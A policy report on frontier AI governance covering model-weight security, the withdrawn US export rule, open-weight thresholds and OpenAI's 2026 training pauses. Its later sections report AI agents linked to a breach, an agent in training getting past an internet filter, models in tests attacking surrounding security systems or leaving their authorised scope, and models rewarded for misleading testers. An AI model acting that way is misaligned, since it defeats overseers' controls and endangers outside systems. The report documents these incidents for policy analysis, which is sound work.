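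Having officials assign auditors deals with the conflict of interest more directly than any rule about fees, because an auditor can't lose a client by being strict if the client never chose it. The developer can still pay for the audit. But officials would need to know enough about frontier AI to tell a good auditor from a bad one, and auditors and developers are already competing to hire people with that knowledge.

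## Security of model weights: the US export rule of 2025 that was withdrawn

A model's weights are the most valuable secret that a careless auditor could help leak. They are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it has the model. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule with detailed requirements for protecting such files abroad. Four months later, before anyone had to comply, it announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The laws now in force largely let developers decide how well to protect their weights.

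### Why a theft cannot be undone

Developers train a model to refuse some requests, run filters on their servers to check what goes in and out, and can close the account of a customer who keeps asking about nerve agents. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters or an account. The stolen copy will still refuse some requests, but the thief can train it to stop, using a small fraction of the computing power it took to make the model.

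The developer also can't get a stolen model back, update it, see what it is doing or switch it off. The theft itself can be quick. A model with 500 billion weights of two bytes each is a one-terabyte file, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy in about 13 minutes if nothing slowed it down. The UK's AI Security Institute took about an hour to contain its own incident in July 2026, which was quick compared with most of that year's cases but too slow to prevent such a copy.

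A thief still needs advanced chips to run a large model. Running one is much easier than training one, which takes thousands of chips and several months, but the need for chips makes stolen weights more useful to a government or a rich criminal group than to a lone amateur.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for weight security comes from Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, who wrote *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) for RAND, an American research organisation. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a system can probably keep out:

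| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals who make a moderate effort and take whatever is easy |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, and insiders such as a dishonest employee |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by those same agencies |

Even SL5, the top level, does not guarantee that such an operation would fail. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn the level into specific requirements, defines it as security that "could plausibly thwart" one.

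The RAND team identified 38 distinct ways to attack model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the testing company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. A developer has to block every route that the attacker it has chosen to defend against could use, because good encryption doesn't help if someone bribes an engineer who has the key.

In 2024, SecurityWeek reported RAND's view that current methods were unlikely to secure future models that have to interact with the internet. By 2026, developers were routinely running agents with internet access.

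### What the export rule required

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Much of the framework, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, concerned advanced chips, but it also created a new control on model weights. Exporters would need a licence to send abroad the weights of any closed model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same figure that California's SB 53 uses.

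The licence requirement covered every country, with large exceptions for 18 allies and partners. An American developer could have sent its weights without a licence to a data centre in London, or to one in India run by an American or British company, if the data centre met certain security conditions. It would have needed a licence to send them to an Indian company, and the bureau's default was to refuse one. The rule also covered closed models trained abroad on chips made with American technology. It did not restrict customers who used a model over the internet.

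Open-weight models were exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. Small companies could build products on them, for instance, and independent researchers could study their safety. Developers could fine-tune an open model without bringing it under the rule if the extra training stayed below 25% of the original computation or 2 × 10²⁵ operations, whichever was higher.

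The rule also exempted the weights of any closed model less capable than the best open model from the licence requirement, because a thief could download something better. The control would therefore have covered fewer closed models as open models improved.

The security conditions are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*. They are unusually concrete for AI regulation:

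- The operator keeps the weights on dedicated devices that no other organisation uses.
- An accredited outside assessor attests every year that the data centre meets the standard the US government applies to its most sensitive unclassified cloud services, plus some extra controls.
- The rooms that hold the servers have no windows, and the site has either a roving guard patrol at all hours or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time.
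- The operator vets everyone who can enter unescorted and runs a programme to detect insider threats.
- Every interface through which someone could reach the weights has a limit on how fast data can leave.

The last condition would require an operator to work out how much data each interface legitimately needed to send and cap it at that rate. If the cap still allowed someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow connection that it had reviewed and secured against copying. For the one-terabyte model above, this restriction would apply from about 63 kilobytes (roughly 10,000 words of text) a second, which is far less than a popular chatbot sends out.

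On paper, the rule covered all five questions. It placed duties on exporters and data-centre operators, and a transfer abroad triggered them. It had a compute threshold, an outside assessor and penalties under export law. Its main weakness was the trigger. The conditions protected weights held abroad, but the leading American developers keep theirs in the United States, as Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. A developer that never transferred its weights abroad would have had no duties under these conditions, however badly it guarded them.

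The conditions also expressly required a report to the bureau if someone stole chips in transit, but had no similar requirement for stolen weights. If the rule had survived, its grade would have been "binding but narrow".

### Withdrawal by press release

Most of the rule's requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, and the security conditions from January 2026. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the whole rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security said the new requirements would have stifled American innovation. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), the Commerce Department also objected to the burden on companies and the harm to diplomatic relations. Nvidia, which sells most of the world's advanced AI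 chips, had also opposed the rule.

The department had earlier called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. That criticism was fair, since the rule ran to 41 pages and gave most countries a quota of chips. But the complaints about diplomacy and lost sales mostly concern chips. The department doesn't seem to have argued that weights needed less protection, so it may have withdrawn the control on weights mainly because that control was in the same document.

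The rule's legal status is less clear than the announcement suggests. The department planned to publish a formal notice of rescission in the Federal Register, but a July 2026 copy of the Bureau of Industry and Security's record there still listed a pending action titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". The security conditions were still printed in the export regulations in August 2026. The government's official agenda had also proposed a smaller step than the press release described, rescinding only "portions" of the rule, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

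A duty that the government has publicly disowned can't count as binding, even if the text is still in print. The Commerce Department has not relied on the control, and it used other powers when it wanted to restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026.

### What has replaced it

The measures that Commerce announced alongside the rescission were about chips, as was its next major rule, in January 2026, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) agreed to consider some chip exports to China case by case. *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that a draft replacement for the Diffusion Rule went to other agencies in February 2026 and that Commerce withdrew it on 13 March without giving a reason. The draft reportedly also dealt with chips. *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports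 that an official described it as preliminary.

The executive order of June 2026 makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property from theft (Slaughter and May, *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight*, 2026), but this policy aim doesn't require developers to do anything. The administration's framework for reviewing new models might cover security in more detail, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that it was still not public in October. In November, Congress argued about stricter export controls in the yearly defence bill, but the push again concerned chips (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

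This focus on chips makes some sense, because chips are physical objects that customs officers can find, and a country without them can't train a frontier model. But a country that steals a model's weights skips the training and needs only enough chips to run the model.

### Access without theft: the June 2026 letters

Since the withdrawal, the closest thing to a federal control on closed models has been an order that applied to one company and lasted 18 days. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later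 Commerce exempted a group of trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

The letter relied on two powers, one over emerging technologies and one over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* says that treating access to a model as an export is novel. The letter was also much stricter about people than the Diffusion Rule, which had exempted the foreign employees of American and allied companies. The letter at first covered even Anthropic's own staff.

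The public explanation for the letter was a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026), officials were reportedly also worried that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. That account has a single source, and Anthropic says nobody in government raised the issue with it.

The suspected method was distillation, in which someone asks a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but the copier never touches the weights. If the report is true, the incident would fall outside most of the rules discussed here:

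- California's category for compromised weights requires someone to access, change or remove them, and also requires a death or injury. Distillation does neither.
- The Diffusion Rule left ordinary online access alone. Its security conditions would have required some operators abroad to protect their interfaces against copying, but not developers serving customers from the United States.
- The EU's duty to protect a model could arguably extend to large-scale copying, although the Act doesn't mention it.

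That leaves the export letter. An order of this kind can stop a developer from giving access to the wrong people, but it contains no security standard, and someone stealing the weights would ignore its licence requirement.

### What binds a developer now

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This is the only duty in force in the EU or the United States that directly requires a frontier developer to have good security. The Act doesn't define "adequate", so the Commission would have to argue its meaning in each case. There is also a dispute over whether the duty covers models in testing, which matters because a thief might well prefer a model that the developer considers too dangerous to release.

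The Code of Practice is more specific. Signatories set a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers their measures should stop, including "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". That corresponds roughly to SL3 on RAND's scale. A developer that expects spies should aim higher, but each developer decides for itself whether to expect them. Like the Diffusion Rule, the Code exempts models less capable than one that anybody can download.

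California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. Weights that stay on the developer's servers presumably count as unreleased even if customers can use the model. The statute sets no minimum level of security, so a developer could comply with this part of the law by promising only strong passwords and using them.

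Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* describes an Illinois duty, starting on 1 January 2027, to adopt safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access. If the duty works through the safety framework, as California's does, it won't begin until 2028.

Laws are even less likely to require developers to report a theft of model weights than to prevent one. In California, the theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the world's best model and secretly used it for a year without hurting anyone, that provision would not require the developer to tell the state. If someone did die as a result, the developer might never find out that its model was involved. The New York and Illinois laws have the same limit.

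The EU Act also applies a harm test, and it is debatable whether stealing model weights counts as serious harm to property when the owner still has its own copy. The Code is clearer because its examples of reportable cybersecurity breaches include the removal of weights, even by the model itself.

| Instrument | Duty to secure weights | Must a developer report a theft that has hurt nobody? | Grade for security in December 2026 |
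|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Adequate" protection | Unclear | Binding, but disputed for models in testing |
| EU Code of Practice | Meet a goal that the developer sets | Yes, if the breach is serious | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Describe practices and follow them | No | Binding but narrow |
| New York and Illinois | Similar to California's | No | Not yet in force |
| US Diffusion Rule | Detailed measures for weights held abroad | Not expressly | Withdrawn |

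South Korea's duty to reduce risks over the life of a model is broad enough to include theft of the weights, but it isn't a security standard. In China, general cybersecurity law requires network operators to protect their systems. The incident-reporting regulation wasn't written with model weights in mind, but it could cover their theft if the authorities considered it serious enough. China would then be stricter than California on this point.

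All the US state laws also omit what RAND calls algorithmic insights, the methods that make a model perform well. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways to steal them and notes that a thief may need only a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. The withdrawn rule partly covered them by requiring operators to put proprietary training techniques in the same security category as weights.

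### What developers disclose about their security

These duties would matter less if buyers, investors and officials could see how well each company guards its models. None of the laws requires a developer to state a RAND level, and a published framework may leave out details for security reasons. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker gives only a personal estimate, saying the information isn't publicly stated anywhere. The speaker adds that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this is becoming less common. Laptops that researchers take home are hard to defend even against SL2 attackers.

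Publishing a developer's security level would help a thief much less than publishing the details behind it. A developer could say that an outside firm had tested its security against SL3 without revealing where its servers are.

Independent checks of security are also scarce. When the Illinois audits begin, they will cover the security part of a developer's framework but will not assess it against any fixed security level. For now, the best evidence any regulator holds may be developers' answers to the EU AI Office's questions about security.

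### Should the law set a fixed standard?

Developers already have a strong reason to protect their model weights, which are very expensive to produce and which RAND calls the "crown jewels" of an AI company. That is an argument for leaving the security of the weights to developers rather than regulating it.

Theft of model weights also harms people other than the developer. A rational developer will spend enough on security to protect its own profits, which may be less than it would take to protect everyone whose computers a stolen model could be used to attack. The developer also has less reason to protect old weights once a newer model replaces them, because they lose most of their commercial value, but they can do as much damage if stolen as they could the year before.

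A more serious objection to a legal standard is the burden on developers. Dedicated machines are expensive for a company that rents computing power, and strict limits on access slow research, including some safety research, because people who study how a model works internally need access to its weights. The leading developers could afford to comply, but they might fall behind foreign competitors that had no such rule.

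Security standards also become outdated. The Diffusion Rule's conditions refer to version 1.0 of a list of goals from the US cybersecurity agency. Each time the agency improved the list, Commerce would have had to amend the rule or leave operators complying with old advice. A detailed standard can also lead operators to focus on passing the assessment, even though attackers will look for weaknesses it didn't cover.

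*SL5 Standard for AI Security* accepts much of this. It calls for standards that are specific to AI data centres, easy to update and designed to keep researchers productive. A legislature could follow that advice by specifying in law which attackers large developers must withstand, such as criminal syndicates and insiders, and having a technical body revise the list of suitable measures every year. California's expert panel has already proposed security standards for developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

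Whether companies can comply with a security rule depends on which attacker it requires them to withstand. No company can confidently promise to withstand a major state's top-priority operation, at least without help from its own government, so a law that required SL5 today might amount to a ban on frontier models. SL3 is much more modest. Signatories of the EU Code have already promised something close to it, and it would rule out the laptops.

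## Developers and models the laws do not reach: open-weight releases

Some developers publish the weights of their models, so anyone can download a model, change it and run it on their own machines. Protecting the weights of these open-weight models from theft would serve no purpose. In 2026 the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Yet those whose training compute has been published or estimated fall far below the compute threshold in the US state laws, and below or very close to the EU's.

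### Rich developers without revenue

Most of SB 53's requirements apply only to companies that exceed both its compute threshold (10²⁶ operations) and its revenue threshold ($500 million a year), according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In October 2025, outside analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded the compute threshold.

Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a developer that meets only the compute test must report critical safety incidents and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. For each new model, it must also publish a short report with facts such as the release date and the intended uses. But it doesn't have to write a safety framework or disclose a risk assessment. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no customers could train one of the world's most capable models and have only these duties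 under the law.

According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would also count a company's spending on AI development, with a threshold of $1 billion over three years. Companies above that threshold would need a safety framework and a yearly independent audit. This would cover well-funded start-ups, but not companies whose models all fall below the compute threshold, which may well include several leading open-weight developers.

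### Three open models against the thresholds

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) give one method based on the hardware and another based on the model's architecture. The usual architectural estimate multiplies three numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of words that a model processes. Active parameters are the weights it uses for any one token. The factor of 6 comes from training, which takes roughly two operations per weight to process a token and four more to calculate how to adjust the weight.

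DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, gives the other two numbers for its V4-Pro model in *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026). The model has 49 billion active parameters and read more than 32 trillion tokens:

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (32 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁴

| Model | Developer | Training compute | Share of EU threshold | Share of US state threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | About 9.4 × 10²⁴, from the formula | 94% | 9.4% |
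| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 5.8 × 10²⁴, estimated by Epoch AI | 58% | 5.8% |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | No estimate in Epoch's table | Unknown | Unknown |

V4-Pro may actually be above the EU threshold. The formula covers only the initial training, but the EU counts cumulative compute, so later training that used about 6% as much compute would put the model over. DeepSeek would then have two weeks to notify the Commission, although it could argue that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones. For GLM-5, the best evidence is Epoch's estimate of 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its predecessor, GLM-4.7. Z.ai would have had to use more than twice that much compute to reach the EU threshold and about 23 times as much to reach the American one.

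None of the three is likely to count as a frontier model under the American laws, so their developers' revenue doesn't matter. In the EU, all three are probably large enough to count as ordinary general-purpose models, for which the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a guideline of 10²³ operations. Their developers must have a copyright policy and must provide a summary of the training data, but a genuinely open licence exempts them from most of the other duties. The safety duties apply only if a model passes 10²⁵ operations or the Commission designates it as a systemic risk, which it can do below that threshold. An open licence gives no exemption from these duties.

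A company that the law covers can also release models outside the law's scope. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b took about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is below the law's threshold, so OpenAI's safety framework doesn't have to apply to it. Under SB 53, reporting an incident caused by the model is "encouraged, but not required".

Epoch's table also suggests that compute has become a poor guide to capability. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scores 126 on Epoch's capability index. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 with less than a third of the compute. The EU's presumption would therefore apply to GPT-4 but not to the more capable Kimi K2.5. xAI's Grok 4 scores about the same as Kimi K2.5 but used perhaps 86 times as much compute, though Epoch marks the Grok figure as speculative.

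Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* largely favours SB 53's limited scope, but its main concern is that capable models will need less compute over time and fall below the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The article says that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, developers would need only a tenth of the compute for the same result after about four and a half years. But training runs are also growing, and Epoch AI projects around 30 notable models above the threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold will probably cover many more models than it does now, including some open ones, while still missing equally capable models that took less compute.

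### What happens to each duty after release

If an open model did cross the thresholds, some duties would work much as they do for a closed model, but others would stop working once people had downloaded the weights.

| Duty | Effect of publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| Assess the risks before release | None |
| Reduce the risks | Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't update their copies |
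| Report incidents | The developer has no record of how people use the model |
| Secure the weights | SB 53 covers only "unreleased" weights, so the duty ends |
| Withdraw or restrict the model | The developer can take down its download page but can't recall copies |
| Undergo an audit | The auditor can check what the developer did before release, but not how people use the model |

Open-weight release weakens incident reporting more than any other safeguard. When someone runs a downloaded model on a rented server, the developer receives no information about its use, so it may never discover an incident and California's reporting deadline may never start. The victim of an attack may not be able to tell which model was used, and even if it can, thousands of people may have copies of that model. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach because it had the agents' records. If the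 attacker had used a downloaded model, no developer would have had such records.

Two of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident make little sense for an open-weight model. Unauthorised access to the weights doesn't apply because the weights are public, and evading the developer's monitoring doesn't apply because the developer doesn't monitor copies on other people's computers. The other two kinds apply only after someone has been hurt or a catastrophe has occurred.

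The safety of an open-weight model therefore depends almost entirely on what the developer does before release. A developer can correct a bad decision about a closed model the following week, but it can't recall dangerous weights once it has published them.

### Modifiers who cross no threshold

Removing an open model's safeguards can take minutes, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Under SB 53, a person is a frontier developer only if they used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of compute. Someone who removes the safeguards from another company's model uses far less. The original developer could argue that the altered version is no longer its model, and if that argument is accepted, nobody has to report anything.

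California's vetoed SB 1047 went a little further by setting a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), which would have covered some well-funded developers who modify existing models. Amendments to the bill limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer". This was a sensible concession to open-weight developers, but it would have left most misuse of their models uncovered.

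Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model, according to Freshfields.

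A modifier that becomes the new provider of a model without systemic risk has to document only its own changes and data, and have a copyright policy for them. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

Very few modifiers will reach that threshold. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁵, which is more than DeepSeek seems to have needed for the initial training of V4-Pro. The Commission set the threshold high so that a company adapting a model to answer questions about insurance doesn't have to meet a frontier developer's obligations.

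Compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Freshfields describes the underlying test as whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing a model's safeguards takes almost no compute and could easily affect systemic risk. The guidelines aren't binding and allow for case-by-case assessment, so the Commission might be able to pursue a company that sold a model with its safeguards removed. But someone who posts such a model online anonymously is unlikely to notify the Commission, whatever the rules require.

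Open-weight models get a grade of "binding but narrow" in both the EU and California, because the laws apply to them in principle but leave out most of the leading models. Modifiers get "binding but narrow" in the EU and "none" in California.

### A lead of a few months

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

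Estimates of open models' lag in hacking ability are similar or somewhat longer. In July, the UK's AISI found that GLM-5.2, the most capable open model it had tested for this, was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

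The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models*, which compares public and private benchmarks, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured gap of four months would actually be nearly eight. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, adds that Epoch's and CAISI's comparisons use simple test setups rather than the coding tools that developers train their models to use.

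Even an eight-month lag between closed and open models is short for a legal process. By the time a yearly audit in Illinois is reported, anyone might already be able to download a model as capable as the one audited. In April 2026, AISI found some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever measured in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the lag stays between four and eight months, open models will match them between August and December.

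Rules that bind only the leading developers therefore delay public access to a dangerous ability but don't prevent it. The delay is useful because it gives software companies time to fix the weaknesses that such models can find. Reports from the leading developers also give officials early warning of what open models will soon be able to do, but no California law makes anyone responsible for acting on that warning. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

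### Reporting beyond the developer

The Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University thinks New York's law already needs such an addition. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) summarise a memo they wrote for the state in October. They note that security researchers have shown how models anyone can run locally could be misused for attacks, and that by early 2026 people had downloaded large numbers of AI agent tools, many of which could browse the web or control a computer.

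The memo's central proposal is that incident reporting should cover the whole "deployment supply chain", because developers of open-weight models can't see most incidents. That could include the company that hosts a model, the one that builds an agent on it and the business that uses the agent. Matias and Zhang would also judge risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and where it operates, instead of by compute. The same model can be harmless in a translation app and dangerous with administrator access to a hospital's network.

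The memo also warns of two problems for any reporting system. Reinforcement learning can reward models for misleading the people who test them or investigate incidents, and there is no reliable way to minimise this. There are also no standards for describing AI incidents, so reports from different companies may not be comparable. The memo proposes developing such standards, making reporting cheaper and requiring people to document conflicts of interest.

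A wider reporting duty would probably reveal accidents more reliably than crimes. A hospital might report that its scheduling agent had deleted records, but a criminal running a modified model at home wouldn't report anything. The duty would also cover many small businesses that know little about AI, so a short form and a high threshold for harm would matter more for them than for OpenAI.

### The case for leaving open models alone

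Independent researchers can examine open models without the developer's permission, and smaller companies can use them to compete without spending billions on training. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions that users can adapt them to their needs and collaborate more easily. The EU says its exemptions recognise the models' transparency and support for research.

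Open-weight models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the July breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. He is probably right about hospitals, but their slowness is also a reason to want cheap defensive tools.

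A developer that publishes its weights can't monitor every user, so a law that required monitoring would in effect ban open releases. If California passed such a law, people could still download models from DeepSeek or Z.ai, and American open-weight developers would lose users to companies that are harder for California to sue.

These arguments are much stronger against duties after release than against testing before it. Because users can remove an open model's safeguards, the more relevant test is one where testers remove them first and measure what the model does without them, as OpenAI did for its hacking tests. The White House's voluntary review reportedly leaves out open models. A common defence is that testing them is pointless because the safeguards can be removed, but this kind of test doesn't rely on the safeguards.

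### Alternatives to a compute threshold

A law could instead cover any model that shows a dangerous ability, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. The World Internet Conference defines frontier AI by capability and sets no compute threshold. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) proposes mandatory government vetting to decide whether a frontier model is safe to release. Either approach could apply to a model that was trained with little compute but turned out to be very good at hacking.

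The drawback of a capability rule is that nobody knows whether it applies until somebody tests the model, and a small developer may not test for the right thing. A compute threshold avoids that problem, so the two could work together. A low compute threshold, perhaps the EU's 10²⁵ or somewhat less, could trigger a fairly cheap test of dangerous abilities, and only models that scored high on it would face the heavier duties. DeepSeek V4-Pro would then need a test, but not necessarily a full safety programme.

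Legislators could also put duties on the companies that host open models or rent out the machines that run them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 and New York's law bind only developers, whereas SB 1047 would have bound compute providers as well. A cloud company can see unusual activity, close an account and identify the customer to the police, none of which the developer of an open model can do. The World Internet Conference recommends dividing responsibility according to who controls the model, its permissions and its applications, and by that standard the host should bear much of it.

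Some customers choose a host because it keeps no data, so a reporting duty would need a rule about records, and businesses would object to having their prompts stored. As models shrink, people can also more easily bypass hosts and cloud providers by running models at home. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, which take up 1.6 terabytes at one byte each, far more memory than a home computer has. But Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year.

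## Authority to stop training or release: the pauses and the suspended launch of 2026

A closed model stays on its developer's servers, so somebody can still stop it during training, before release or afterwards. In 2026 OpenAI paused its own training twice and cancelled a launch, without any official ordering it to stop. Anthropic switched off two models it had just released because of an order the US government issued under export law.

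### OpenAI's pauses

When OpenAI traced the Hugging Face breach to its own agents in July, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then let the work resume one job at a time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

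The other cause was Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking ability (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy on dangerous capabilities, a model is critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. According to Fortune (2026), the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, and this was the company's first pause for safety reasons.

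OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and judged the safeguards good enough for release. Some of the evidence came from tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. That is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the tests and decided what result was good enough.

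Astra began reaching customers on 3 September, and the next pause followed within weeks. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

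At the end of the month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the original Astra for improving in this respect. The cancelled launch is fairly good evidence that a company will sometimes act on a bad test result when doing so is expensive.

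Outsiders had little chance to check any of these decisions. OpenAI promised to resume training when it was confident in its new safeguards, which left that judgment to the company. An official told Axios that the White House knew about Astra's delay because OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" it (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

OpenAI's own procedure can stop an activity much faster than any regulator could. If its monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the research, safety and security teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. An official who had to write a letter first would have been too slow to help during the Hugging Face attack,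 so a legal power over training would probably need to include a duty on developers to run such a system. OpenAI has asked California to amend SB 53 to require monitoring during training and evaluation.

### A pledge the law can enforce, and one that disappeared

Under SB 53, California can enforce a developer's promise to pause while that promise remains in its published framework. If the Preparedness Framework counts as part of OpenAI's published framework, OpenAI would have risked a penalty by continuing with Astra instead of pausing. But the Attorney General could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the training, and OpenAI was free to amend the promise.

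Anthropic had similarly promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran its safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies on published plans for improving safety and on risk reports.

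The company reasoned that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace. This is a serious argument, because nothing would have obliged OpenAI or Google to stop training if Anthropic had done so in February.

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Critics argue that leading developers are rarely far ahead of one another, so the condition removes the promise in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Every other developer can make the same excuse. OpenAI's pauses later that year show that the headline was premature, although two weeks is much less than the open-ended halt that Anthropic had once promised.

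Both sides of this dispute have reason to want a rule that binds all developers at once, which a company cannot create by making promises about its own conduct.

### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. The Commerce Department's letter restricting foreign nationals' access arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Willison (2026), a software developer, had a script checking Fable 5 once a minute, and it lost access at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter.

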